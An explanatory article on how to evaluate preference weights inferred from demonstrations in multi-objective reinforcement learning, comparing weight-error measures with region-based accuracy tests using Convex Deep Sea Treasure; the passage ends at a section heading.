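# Evaluating inferred preferences in multi-objective reinforcement learning by the returns they achieve

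## What preference inference produces and what there is to score

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to collect as much total reward as it can. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective. For example, an agent running a set of electricity generators has to keep both fuel cost and emissions low, but cheaper power is often dirtier. Which policy is best depends on how much each objective counts.

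Preference inference tries to recover the preferences of a demonstrator, either a person or an artificial agent, from recordings of its behaviour. An inference method outputs preference weights, which are non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to one. It is difficult to tell whether those weights are right, and it helps to be clear first about what they stand for.

People are bad at giving their weights when asked. *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Ikenaga and Arai, 2024) describes a decision-maker's preferences as generally tacit knowledge. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) gives the example of a portfolio manager who cares more about future profit than about risk but can tell only by trial and error whether profit should get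 a weight of 0.7 or 0.8. The paper adds that a small mistake in the stated weight can produce a very different policy.

### Return vectors, utility and the best trade-offs

Suppose a commuter can take a taxi, at a cost of 20 and a travel time of 10, or a train, at a cost of 5 and a travel time of 30. The example comes from Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*. Written as rewards, with minus signs because less is better, the taxi yields (−20, −10) and the train (−5, −30). These are return vectors. For a policy $\pi$ that acts over many steps, the return vector is the expected total of the reward vectors $\mathbf{r}_t$ received along the way:

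$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_{t}\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards; at 1 they count in full.

To choose between return vectors, the commuter needs to turn each into a single number, its utility. This is usually a weighted sum, $u = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the preference weights. With equal weights on cost and time, the taxi has utility −15 and the train −17.5, so the commuter prefers the taxi. With weights of 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on time, the taxi has utility −17 and the train −12.5, so the commuter prefers the train.

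A weighted sum can represent the commuter's preferences only if the commuter trades money for time at a fixed rate, which is false of someone who can never be late for work. The inference methods below all assume a weighted sum, and Lu, Mannion and Mason leave other kinds of utility to future work.

Some options can be ruled out whatever the weights. Two commuters who share a taxi split the fare, which gives each of them (−10, −10). Sharing is cheaper than taking a taxi alone and just as fast, so nobody who cares only about cost and time has a reason to take one alone. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors for which no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Here it contains the return vectors of the shared taxi and the train.

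The convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, meaning some $\pi$ with $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \max_{\pi'} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$. The commuter's set needs both surviving options, since the train is best when the weight on cost is above 0.8 and the shared taxi is best below that. In other problems the convex coverage set is much smaller than the Pareto front, which affects the choice of test environment.

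### From demonstrations to weights

The inference task reverses the commuter's calculation. The demonstrator acts on true weights $\mathbf{w}$, and the inference method receives the demonstrations and outputs inferred weights $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$. The method already has the reward signals, unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward function is unknown. In most of the work described here, the method receives only the total reward that each demonstration earned on each objective, although Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in a journal article also titled *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, also tried counts of how often the demonstrator visited each position.

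Three methods recur in the comparisons. The first is the projection method, which Ikenaga and Arai introduced in 2018. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the method picks random weights, trains a new agent on them from scratch, and compares that agent's expected return with the demonstrator's. It repeats this with other weights until the two returns agree.

Takayama and Arai replaced the random search in 2022 with multiplicative-weights apprenticeship learning (MWAL). After each round of training, MWAL adjusts the weight of every objective $n$ by the gap between the current agent's return $\mu_n$ and the demonstrator's return $\mu_{E,n}$:

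$$w_n \leftarrow w_n\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2\log k}{N}}\right)^{-(\mu_n-\mu_{E,n})}$$

Here $k$ is the number of objectives and $N$ is the total number of rounds. Because the bracket is always greater than one, the update lowers the weight of any objective on which the agent earns more than the demonstrator did and raises the weight of any on which it earns less. If the agent collects more treasure than the demonstrator but takes longer, the next round puts less weight on treasure and more on time. This update gives the search a direction, but each round still requires training a new agent.

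Dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI), the method of Lu, Mannion and Mason, does its training up front. It first trains a single agent that takes preference weights as input and acts accordingly. (In small environments, this weight-conditioned agent is a collection of lookup tables, one for each weight setting on a fine grid.) The agent then runs with many different weight settings, and a small neural network learns to map the total rewards from each run back to the weights that produced them. Inferring the weights behind a new demonstration then takes one pass through the network, which Lu and colleagues report took under a second in all the environments they tested. The projection method and MWAL have to repeat their whole search for each new demonstrator.

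The methods also differ in what they optimise. The projection method and MWAL search for weights whose return matches the demonstrator's, while DWPI trains a network to minimise the mean squared error between the true and inferred weights. Comparing the methods by weight error therefore scores DWPI on the quantity it was trained to reduce, and the other two on a quantity they were not designed to reduce.

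Other methods can produce the same output. Lu and colleagues point to convex hull value iteration, a 2008 algorithm that learns the best policies for all weights at once. Each action the demonstrator takes then rules out some weights, leaving the rest as the inferred set. *Learning from Diverse Experts* extends the task to several demonstrators and learns their different preferences together. Some methods instead ask the user questions, such as which of two solutions is better, and use the answers to narrow down the weights.

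### Why the demonstrator is usually simulated

Checking $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ against $\mathbf{w}$ requires knowing $\mathbf{w}$, whichever method produced the estimate. Nobody knows a human demonstrator's weights, including the human, which is why they have to be inferred. Evaluators therefore use artificial demonstrators. They choose the weights, run a trained agent with those weights, and give the inference method only the recorded behaviour. They can then compare the inferred weights with the ones they chose. Lu and colleagues generated all their demonstrations this way in 2023, and the 2024 article again leaves real human demonstrations to future work.

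Preferences are easier to infer from a simulated demonstrator than from a person, because the simulated one does maximise a weighted sum, and does so competently except where the experimenters add mistakes on purpose. These methods assume both things. Lu and colleagues state that they take demonstrations to be optimal or nearly so, and expected rewards to depend only on the demonstrator's preferences. DWPI probably has a further advantage, because the agents that supply its test demonstrations are of the same kind as the agent that supplied its training data. A good score on such a test is evidence that the method can recover the weights from behaviour when the weights determine behaviour in the way it assumes, but it is much weaker evidence that the method can infer people's preferences.

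### Convex Deep Sea Treasure

Convex Deep Sea Treasure, the simplest environment in this literature, has ten outcomes worth considering, few enough to check by hand. An agent steers a submarine over a ten-by-eleven grid. It starts in the top left corner and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the more valuable ones are further away. The episode ends when the submarine reaches a treasure or after 1,000 moves.

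The two objectives are time and treasure. The time reward is −1 for every move, and the treasure reward is zero until the submarine reaches a treasure, when it equals the treasure's value. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) designed this version in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and used no discounting, so the time return is minus the number of moves. Each treasure has one outcome on the Pareto front, which the submarine achieves by taking a shortest route to it.

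The table lists these ten outcomes with the payoffs that Mannion and colleagues report. The last two columns show each outcome's utility for two demonstrators, one who weights time at 0.9 and treasure at 0.1, and one who weights them at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Outcome | Time return | Treasure return | Utility at (0.9, 0.1) | Utility at (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −3 | 34 | 0.7 | 8.1 |
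| 3 | −5 | 58 | 1.3 | 13.9 |
| 4 | −7 | 78 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 | −8 | 86 | 1.4 | 20.2 |
| 6 | −9 | 92 | 1.1 | 21.3 |
| 7 | −13 | 112 | −0.5 | 24.5 |
| 8 | −14 | 116 | −1.0 | 25.0 |
| 9 | −17 | 122 | −3.1 | 24.7 |
| 10 | −19 | 124 | −4.7 | 23.9 |

The demonstrator with a weight of 0.1 on treasure does best with outcome 4, a treasure of 78 after seven moves. The one with a weight of 0.3 does best with outcome 8. As the treasure weight rises from 0 to 1, the best choice moves through all ten outcomes in order. The weights where it changes, called corner weights, agree up to rounding with the ranges of treasure weight that Lu and colleagues published in 2023.

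Convex Deep Sea Treasure is usable for preference inference because its Pareto front is convex. Its predecessor, plain Deep Sea Treasure, has the same ten distances but different treasure values, and all ten outcomes lie on the Pareto front there too. But when Mannion and colleagues trained agents on weighted sums in that older version, the agents ended up with only two of the ten outcomes, which were the treasure worth 1 after one move and the treasure worth 124 after nineteen. The other eight are never the best choice for any weights. A demonstrator who fetched the treasure worth 74 in seventeen moves would be making a sensible trade-off, since nothing beats it on both objectives, but no preference weights would explain the choice, so an inference method would have no right answer to find.

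In the convex version, every outcome is best for some weights, so whichever of the ten treasures a competent demonstrator goes for, there are weights for a method to find. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) trained agents on this version with 100 evenly spaced weight settings, and after 1,200 episodes the agents had found all ten outcomes.

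### Weights, policies and returns

Given the true weights and the inferred weights, an evaluator can compare the weights themselves, the policies they lead to, or the returns those policies earn.

Comparing the weights takes by far the least computation. The evaluator computes the distance between the two lists of weights, called the weight error, without running anything in the environment.

Comparing policies takes more work. The evaluator needs one agent that acts on the true weights and another that acts on the inferred weights, and then checks whether they choose the same actions in the same situations. This test can be too strict. For example, the submarine can reach the treasure worth 58 in five moves by going right twice and then down three times, or by going right, down, right, down, down. These are different policies, but a demonstrator who cares only about time and treasure has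 no reason to prefer either.

Differences of that sort do not affect a comparison of returns. The evaluator runs both agents, adds up what each earns on every objective, and compares the two return vectors, either directly or after converting them into utility with the true weights. In the submarine example, both routes earn (−5, 58), so the comparison finds no difference. The evaluator needs the environment, or a good simulation of it, and an agent trained well enough that its return reflects the weights it was given and not poor training.

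The choice between these is older than preference inference in multi-objective problems. The projection method and MWAL descend from apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng (2004) set out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward function, but said that it may never recover that function.

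## Why comparing the weights themselves misleads

As the preference weights change, the best policy stays the same over a range of weights and then switches to another at a particular value. The error between the true and inferred weights does not reflect where these switches occur, so it can be large when both sets of weights lead to identical behaviour and tiny when they lead to different behaviour.

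### Three measures of weight error

The mean squared error averages the squared gaps between the true weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the inferred weights $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ over the $k$ objectives:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=1}^{k}(w_n-\hat{w}_n)^2$$

Cosine alignment treats the two lists of weights as arrows and measures the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{w}}\rVert}$$

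The cosine alignment of two weight vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and, because weights are never negative, cannot fall below 0. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. That suits preference weights, since doubling every weight doubles the utility of every policy and doesn't change which is best. In Traffic, one of the test environments, an agent collects items near a busy road. Lu and colleagues gave the weights of its most cautious demonstrator as 0.01, 0.45, 0.09, 0.44 and 0.01 in 2023, and as 1, 50, 10, 50 and 1 in 2024. These are the same preferences up to rounding, and their cosine alignment is almost exactly 1, but the mean squared error between them is about 1,000. Mean squared error makes sense only after both lists are scaled to the same sum.

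The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes from probability theory, where it measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(\mathbf{w}\,\|\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}) = \sum_{n=1}^{k} w_n \ln\frac{w_n}{\hat{w}_n}$$

It applies here because preference weights, like probabilities, are non-negative and sum to one. Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026) explain in *From Intents to Actions* that picking one objective at random, with the weights as probabilities, gives an expected reward equal to the weighted sum.

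KL divergence is infinite if the inferred weight on an objective is zero and the true weight is not. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues replaced every zero with 0.00001. Any such constant $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, and the score depends on it. An objective with true weight $w_n$ and inferred weight zero contributes $w_n\ln(w_n/\varepsilon)$, so each tenfold cut in $\varepsilon$ adds about $2.3\,w_n$ to the total.

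The choice of constant has a large effect in practice. For the cautious demonstrator in Traffic, the projection method put zero weight on avoiding collisions, where the true weight was 0.44. The divergence calculated from the published weights is 4.4 with a constant of 0.00001, but the same weights would give 2.4 with a constant of 0.001 and 9.5 with 0.0000000001.

The choice of constant can change which of two inferences looks better. Suppose the submarine's demonstrator puts a weight of 0.03 on treasure and so takes the treasure worth 1, one move away. One method infers a treasure weight of 0, which leads to the same treasure, while another infers 0.18, which sends the submarine thirteen moves away for the treasure worth 112. With a constant of 0.00001, the divergence is 0.21 for the weight of 0 and 0.11 for the weight of 0.18, so the wrong inference looks better. With a constant of 0.001,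 the divergence for the weight of 0 falls to 0.07 and the order reverses. An inferred weight of 0 is realistic, because the projection method returned one for a demonstrator who went for the treasure worth 1.

A better constant would not fix the main problem, which affects all three measures and comes from how weights determine behaviour.

### Weight regions

In Convex Deep Sea Treasure there are only two weights, so one number describes both. Let $w$ be the weight on treasure, which leaves $1-w$ for time. A policy with time return $T$ and treasure return $R$ then has utility

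$$u(w) = (1-w)\,T + w\,R = T + w\,(R-T)$$

This is a straight line in $w$. For the treasure worth 34, three moves away, the line is $-3+37w$. For the treasure worth 124, nineteen moves away, it is $-19+143w$, which starts lower and rises faster.

If all ten lines are drawn on one graph, the best policy at any weight is the one whose line is highest there. The best achievable utility follows the top edge of the bundle, called the upper envelope:

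$$U(w) = \max_i\, u_i(w)$$

The envelope consists of straight pieces, each belonging to one policy. The weights covered by a policy's piece are its weight region.

A weight region is convex, which means that if a policy is the best choice at both weights $\mathbf{w}$ and weights $\mathbf{w}'$, it is also the best choice at any blend $\lambda\mathbf{w}+(1-\lambda)\mathbf{w}'$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Because utility is linear in the weights, every policy's utility at the blend is the same blend of its utilities at $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$. A policy that does at least as well as every rival at both $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$ therefore does at least as well at the blend.

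The same argument works with more than two objectives. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves the general result for costs to be minimised, which only reverses the signs. The proof assumes that every weight vector has a best option and that the set of outcomes meets a technical condition. Under these assumptions, each region includes its border, and where two regions meet they share a whole face, on which both options are equally good. With three objectives, for example, the possible weights fill a triangle. If there are finitely many policies, their regions are polygons that cover the triangle and meet along their edges.

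### Corner weights

The corners of these regions have a general definition, which Lu and colleagues take from earlier work on multi-objective planning. Given policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$ with return vectors $\mathbf{V}^{\pi_i}$, consider all combinations of a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a number $v$ that satisfy

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi_i} \le v \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_n w_n = 1, \qquad w_n \ge 0$$

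The first condition requires $v$ to be at least as high as every policy's utility, so these combinations fill the space on and above the upper envelope. That space is a polyhedron, a solid with flat sides. The corner weights are the weight vectors at its vertices, where pieces of the envelope meet. With $k$ objectives, $k$ policies normally have to tie at a vertex in the interior of the weight space. Bachtler also proves that solving the problem at the vertices of the weight regions, and keeping every tied solution, is enough to find every Pareto-optimal solution that is best for at least one weight vector.

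With two objectives, a corner weight is simply the place where two neighbouring lines cross. (Weights of exactly 0 and 1 are also vertices under the general definition, but the best policy does not change there.) To find the crossing, compare a treasure with the next one further out. Going on to the further one takes $\Delta T$ more moves and brings in $\Delta R$ more treasure. The two are equally good when the extra time costs as much utility as the extra treasure adds, $(1-w)\,\Delta T = w\,\Delta R$, which gives

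$$w^* = \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta T+\Delta R}$$

The treasure worth 34 takes two more moves to reach than the treasure worth 1 and is worth 33 more, so the first corner weight is 2/35. The treasure worth 58 takes another two moves and is worth 24 more, so the next is 2/26, or 1/13. The table shows the result for all ten treasures.

| Treasure | Utility at treasure weight $w$ | Best from | Best until | Width of region |
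|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-1+2w$ | 0 | 2/35 (0.057) | 0.057 |
| 34 | $-3+37w$ | 2/35 | 1/13 (0.077) | 0.020 |
| 58 | $-5+63w$ | 1/13 | 1/11 (0.091) | 0.014 |
| 78 | $-7+85w$ | 1/11 | 1/9 (0.111) | 0.020 |
| 86 | $-8+94w$ | 1/9 | 1/7 (0.143) | 0.032 |
| 92 | $-9+101w$ | 1/7 | 1/6 (0.167) | 0.024 |
| 112 | $-13+125w$ | 1/6 | 1/5 (0.200) | 0.033 |
| 116 | $-14+130w$ | 1/5 | 1/3 (0.333) | 0.133 |
| 122 | $-17+139w$ | 1/3 | 1/2 (0.500) | 0.167 |
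| 124 | $-19+143w$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.500 |

Comparing neighbouring treasures is enough here because the corner weights are in increasing order. If a corner weight were smaller than the one before it, the line for the treasure between them would lie below the envelope everywhere, and no weights would make that treasure the best choice. This happens to eight of the ten treasures in plain Deep Sea Treasure.

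### Large errors that change nothing and small errors that do

The regions differ greatly in width. Six of the ten policies, those for the treasures worth 34 to 112, fall within treasure weights of 0.057 to 0.2, which is one seventh of the full range. The policy for the treasure worth 124 covers the whole upper half. Lu and colleagues describe "imbalanced clusters" in the policy space and attribute the poor results of the projection method and MWAL in the middle regions to the small size of those regions. An error of 0.02 in the treasure weight can skip a region altogether. At a weight of 0.075 the best treasure is worth 34, and at 0.095 it is worth 78, with the treasure worth 58 in between.

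Two pairs of weights show how weight error can mislead in both directions. In Pair 1, the demonstrator's true treasure weight is 0.75 and the inferred one is 0.51. In Pair 2, the true weight is 0.11 and the inferred one is 0.12.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True and inferred treasure weight | 0.75 and 0.51 | 0.11 and 0.12 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0576 | 0.0001 |
| Cosine alignment | 0.903 (an angle of 25°) | 0.9999 (an angle of 0.7°) |
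| KL divergence | 0.121 | 0.0005 |
| Treasure fetched with each weight | 124 and 124 | 78 and 86 |

Pair 2 is the far better inference by all three measures, with a mean squared error 576 times smaller. But both weights in Pair 1 lie above 1/2, so a submarine acting on either one goes to the same treasure in the same number of moves. The weights in Pair 2 lie on either side of the corner weight at 1/9, and they lead to different treasures. The demonstrator in Pair 2 would lose very little utility from the mistake, because the two policies give nearly the same utility so close to a corner weight. Still, an evaluator who used weight error to judge whether the inferred weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour would be wrong about both pairs.

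Published results contain a similar disagreement. In Item Gathering, an environment where an agent collects coloured items alongside a second agent, MWAL did much worse than the projection method on weights but better on utility. Lu and colleagues reported how far DWPI's errors fell below those of these two methods. For optimal demonstrations, DWPI's mean squared error on the weights was 85.91% below the projection method's and 98.1% below MWAL's, so MWAL's error was about seven times the projection method's. When they compared the utility obtained with the true weights and with the inferred ones, DWPI's error was 90.67% below the projection method's and 82.62% below MWAL's, so MWAL's error was only about half the projection method's.

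This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The figures summarise only four demonstrators, and it is unclear from the paper whether the utility of the policy for the inferred weights was calculated with the true weights or the inferred ones.

### Optimal behaviour identifies a region, not a point

Someone who watches a demonstrator fetch the treasure worth 124 can conclude only that the treasure weight is at least 0.5. Demonstrators with weights of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same trip every time. If every trip starts from the same corner of the grid and every demonstrator acts optimally, a thousand recordings narrow down the weight no more than one does.

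The same difficulty arises throughout reward learning. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They call the reward function partially identifiable in such cases. Preference inference is easier than most reward learning because the reward signals are known, but it still can't distinguish between weights in the same region.

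The weights DWPI infers illustrate this. When Lu and colleagues gave it an optimal demonstration that ended at the treasure worth 124, it inferred a treasure weight of 0.75, the middle of the region from 0.5 to 1. It inferred 0.42 for the treasure worth 122 and 0.26 for the one worth 116, both close to the middle of their regions. A network trained to minimise squared error should do this, because its training data pair the same demonstration with many different weights, and the mean of those weights gives the smallest average squared error. The 0.75 therefore identifies the demonstrator's region but doesn't measure how much this particular demonstrator cares about treasure.

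Even a perfect method therefore has a weight error. Suppose an evaluator draws true treasure weights uniformly between 0 and 1, and a method always finds the right region and returns its midpoint. Within a region of width $b$, the average squared error is $b^2/12$. A fraction $b$ of the demonstrators fall in that region, so the overall average is the sum of $b^3/12$ over all ten regions, or about 0.0110. The region for the treasure worth 124 accounts for about 94% of that.

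Suppose a second method cannot distinguish the six crowded policies. It estimates 0.129, the middle of their shared range, for all six, and otherwise gives the same estimates as the first, perfect method. The estimate of 0.129 leads to the treasure worth 86, so the second method gets the treasure wrong for five of the ten outcomes. Yet its mean squared error is about 0.0113, only 2% higher than the first method's. An evaluator comparing only those two errors would probably call the methods equally good.

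How serious this is depends on the environment. If an environment offered a continuous range of trade-offs along a smoothly curved Pareto front, each weight vector would have its own optimal policy, and optimal behaviour would reveal the weights exactly. But an environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and for any fixed weights, one of those policies is optimal. Finitely many regions therefore cover all the possible weights, so at least some of them must be wide enough to hide differences between demonstrators.

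A demonstrator's mistakes might narrow down their weight further. If someone wavers between two treasures only when they are nearly tied, then their weight is near a corner whenever they waver. An inference method could use this only with a good model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes.

### Changing the units of a reward

The corner weights also depend on the units in which each reward is measured. Suppose the designer of the environment multiplies every treasure by a constant $c$. The extra treasure from going further becomes $c\,\Delta R$, and the corner weight becomes

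$$w^* = \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta T + c\,\Delta R}$$

This moves every corner weight. Counting treasure in tens, so that $c$ is 0.1 and the largest treasure is worth 12.4, moves the first corner weight from 0.057 to 0.377 and the last from 0.5 to 0.909. The region of the furthest treasure shrinks from half of the range to less than a tenth, and that of the nearest grows to more than a third. The crowding between 0.057 and 0.2 therefore results partly from the numbers the designers chose. Most steps from one treasure to the next gain at least four units of treasure per extra move, so even a demonstrator with a small treasure weight finds them worthwhile.

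When treasure is counted in tens, a demonstrator needs new weights to express the same tastes. The ratio of treasure weight to time weight must be ten times as large, so a treasure weight of 0.75 becomes 0.968. Converting the weights of both pairs this way leaves all four submarines heading for the same treasures as before, but the gaps between true and inferred weights change a great deal.

| Treasure counted in | Gap between the treasure weights in Pair 1 | Gap between the treasure weights in Pair 2 |
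|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| Tens | 0.055 | 0.024 |
| Hundreds | 0.0062 | 0.0065 |

In the original units, the gap in Pair 1 is 24 times the gap in Pair 2. With treasure counted in hundreds, the gap in Pair 2 is slightly larger. The demonstrators and the inferences are the same in both cases, so which inference is closer to the truth depends on the units. Reinforcement learning researchers routinely rescale rewards before training, and two groups that rescale the same environment differently will report weight errors that cannot be compared.

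## Scoring when the Pareto front is known: checking the weight region

An evaluator who knows the whole Pareto front can check whether the true and inferred weights lie in the same weight region, without measuring the distance between them. If they do, the same policy is best for both. Changing the units of a reward does not affect the result, because the weights and the region borders change together.

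### The region test

With two objectives, the evaluator calculates the corner weights from the return vectors and finds the interval that each weight falls in. For the two pairs of treasure weights compared earlier, the evaluator correctly accepts 0.51 as an inference for 0.75 and rejects 0.12 as an inference for 0.11.

With more objectives the regions are harder to draw, but the evaluator doesn't have to draw them. Given the return vectors of the policies in the convex coverage set, the evaluator works out every policy's utility with the true weights and again with the inferred weights, and checks whether the same policy comes out best:

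$$\arg\max_i\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi_i} = \arg\max_i\, \hat{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi_i}$$

Lu and colleagues turned this check into an accuracy score in 2024. They went through an evenly spaced grid of true weights, $\mathcal{W}^{\eta}$, and divided the number of correct inferences by the number of weights on the grid:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{|\mathcal{W}^{\eta}|}$$

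The step $\eta$ was 0.01 in Convex Deep Sea Treasure, which gives 101 treasure weights from 0 to 1.

### Results in Convex Deep Sea Treasure

The 2023 paper used a simpler count. Lu and colleagues tested each method on the ten treasures, once with optimal demonstrations and once with sub-optimal ones, in which the submarine took one or two unnecessary moves. They reported these accuracies:

| Method | Optimal demonstrations | Sub-optimal demonstrations |
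|---|---|---|
| DWPI | 100% | 100% |
| Projection method | 80% | 90% |
| MWAL | 90% | 80% |

The last figure looks like a mistake. With sub-optimal demonstrations, MWAL inferred a treasure weight of 0.005 for the treasure worth 58, 0.39 for the one worth 92 and 0.68 for the one worth 122. All three are in the wrong region, so the accuracy should be 70%.

With only ten cases, each miss lowers the score by ten percentage points, and the ranking of the two older methods depends on one or two treasures. The projection method even did better with flawed demonstrations than with perfect ones, probably by luck, since it picks its weights at random.

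Rounding also matters in regions this narrow. Nearly all the published weights are rounded to two decimals. DWPI's 0.11 for the treasure worth 78 could be anything from 0.105 to 0.115, and the region ends at 0.111, so the unrounded weight could fall inside or outside it. An evaluator should test unrounded weights.

In the 2024 evaluation, half of the demonstrations were sub-optimal, and DWPI again scored 100%. Lu and colleagues describe this as 20% higher than the projection method and 42% higher than MWAL. The two older methods therefore scored 80% and 58% if these figures are percentage points, or about 83% and 70% if they are relative improvements.

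The setup favoured DWPI to some extent. The test weights came from the same grid as the weights for DWPI's training demonstrations, and both sets of demonstrations had the same even mix of optimal and sub-optimal behaviour. Reusing the weights probably matters little in this environment, because a weight between grid points would not produce an optimal outcome that DWPI had never seen. It could matter a lot in an environment with thousands of policies, so the evaluator should test on weights left out of training.

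### Which weights to test

A method that ignores the demonstration and always returns a treasure weight of 0.75 is right for every true weight from 0.51 to 1 on the 0.01 grid. That is 50 of the 101 weights, so it scores about 50%. If each of the ten treasures counts once, as in the 2023 test, it scores 10%.

The inferences published in 2023 can be rescored in the same way. The table uses the region borders that Lu and colleagues published. Its scores depend on the assumption that a method infers the same weight for all demonstrators who fetch the same treasure.

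| Inferences | Each treasure counts once | Each grid weight counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.75 | 10% | 50% |
| Projection method, optimal demonstrations | 80% | 95% |
| Projection method, sub-optimal demonstrations | 90% | 98% |
| MWAL, optimal demonstrations | 90% | 98% |
| MWAL, sub-optimal demonstrations | 70% | 79% |
| DWPI, both kinds | 100% | 100% |

On the grid, the projection method loses only five points for missing two treasures, because their regions together contain five grid weights. MWAL loses 17 points on a single treasure, the one worth 122.

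A uniform grid estimates the share of demonstrators a method gets right if their weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. We rarely have reason to believe they are, and "evenly" depends on the units. If treasure is counted in tens, the region of the furthest treasure contains only ten of the 101 grid weights, so always returning a weight from that region would score about 10%. Counting each policy once removes the dependence on units and shows whether a method can tell all the behaviours apart, but a trade-off that almost nobody would choose then counts as much as a common one. It is best to report both scores, along with the score of the best constant guess.

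Another option is to change the environment. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a discount factor of 0.95 and a redesigned Deep Sea Treasure map in which each treasure is the best choice for roughly 10% of the weights. On that map, the two ways of counting give nearly the same result, and no constant guess scores much above 10%.

### Weight regions in inverse reinforcement learning

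Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had already worked with the same regions under another name. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the behavioural equivalence class of a policy as the set of reward functions under which that policy is optimal. When the reward is a weighted sum, the class consists of all weights that satisfy

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(s,a)}-\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(s,b)}\big)\ge 0$$

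for every state $s$, every optimal action $a$ in that state and every alternative action $b$. Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(s,a)}$ is the return vector from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Each condition describes a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the class is the overlap of all these half-spaces.

This lets an evaluator find the region of the true weights without knowing the rest of the Pareto front. The evaluator needs one optimal policy for those weights and a model of the environment accurate enough to predict the results of each alternative action.

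The conditions are stricter than the test above because they cover every state. Suppose one demonstrator has a treasure weight of 0.02 and another has 0.05. From the top left corner of the grid, the usual start, both fetch the treasure worth 1. From the top right corner, the treasure worth 92 is eight moves away and the one worth 116 is nine. The demonstrator with a weight of 0.02 fetches the treasure worth 92, and the one with 0.05 fetches the treasure worth 116. Their weights lie in the same region for trips from the usual start but in different behavioural equivalence classes.

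Demonstrations from unusual starting points can therefore narrow down the weights when more recordings of the usual trip cannot. Brown and Niekum built an algorithm that picks demonstrations to determine the borders of the class. In 20 random grid worlds, they compared it with an older algorithm that picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of weights still possible. Policies learned from the older algorithm's demonstrations chose a wrong action in 19% to 31% of states, compared with 0.7% for policies learned from the new algorithm's demonstrations. Part of the gap arises because volumes are hard to estimate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithms' different aims.

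Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, turned the half-spaces into a test of whether a robot shares a human's values. They count the robot as aligned if every policy that is optimal for the robot's weights is also optimal for the human's. To check this, they list the differences $\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(s,a)}-\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(s,b)}$ between optimal and sub-optimal actions under the human's weights as the rows of a matrix $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, remove the redundant rows, and test whether

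$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}\,\hat{\mathbf{w}} > 0$$

holds in every row, where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ stands for the robot's weights. Once they have the matrix, they can test any number of robots without training a single new policy. An evaluator of preference inference could do the same with any number of inferred weights for one demonstrator.

The inequality is strict because two policies tie on the border of a region, and one of them may be wrong for the human. For example, in Convex Deep Sea Treasure, the projection method inferred a treasure weight of 0.2 for the treasure worth 112, and Lu and colleagues counted this as correct. But 0.2 is a corner weight, at which the treasures worth 112 and 116 both have a utility of 12. An agent with this weight could fetch either, so the inference fails under the strict rule.

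In random grid worlds, testing the robot's weights directly gave perfect accuracy, as the theory predicts. Asking the robot which of two trajectories it prefers was also perfectly accurate, and this works even when its weights are hidden. For robots whose actions are all that can be observed, Brown and colleagues checked the actions in a few chosen states, but these tests sometimes passed misaligned robots.

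The next experiment, in a driving simulation, did not assume that the human could state any weights. Instead, the human compared pairs of trajectories, and each answer limited the possible weights to a half-space. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot study produced a test with 72% accuracy, and it was the only one of these experiments to use real people's preferences.

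### Computing the front first

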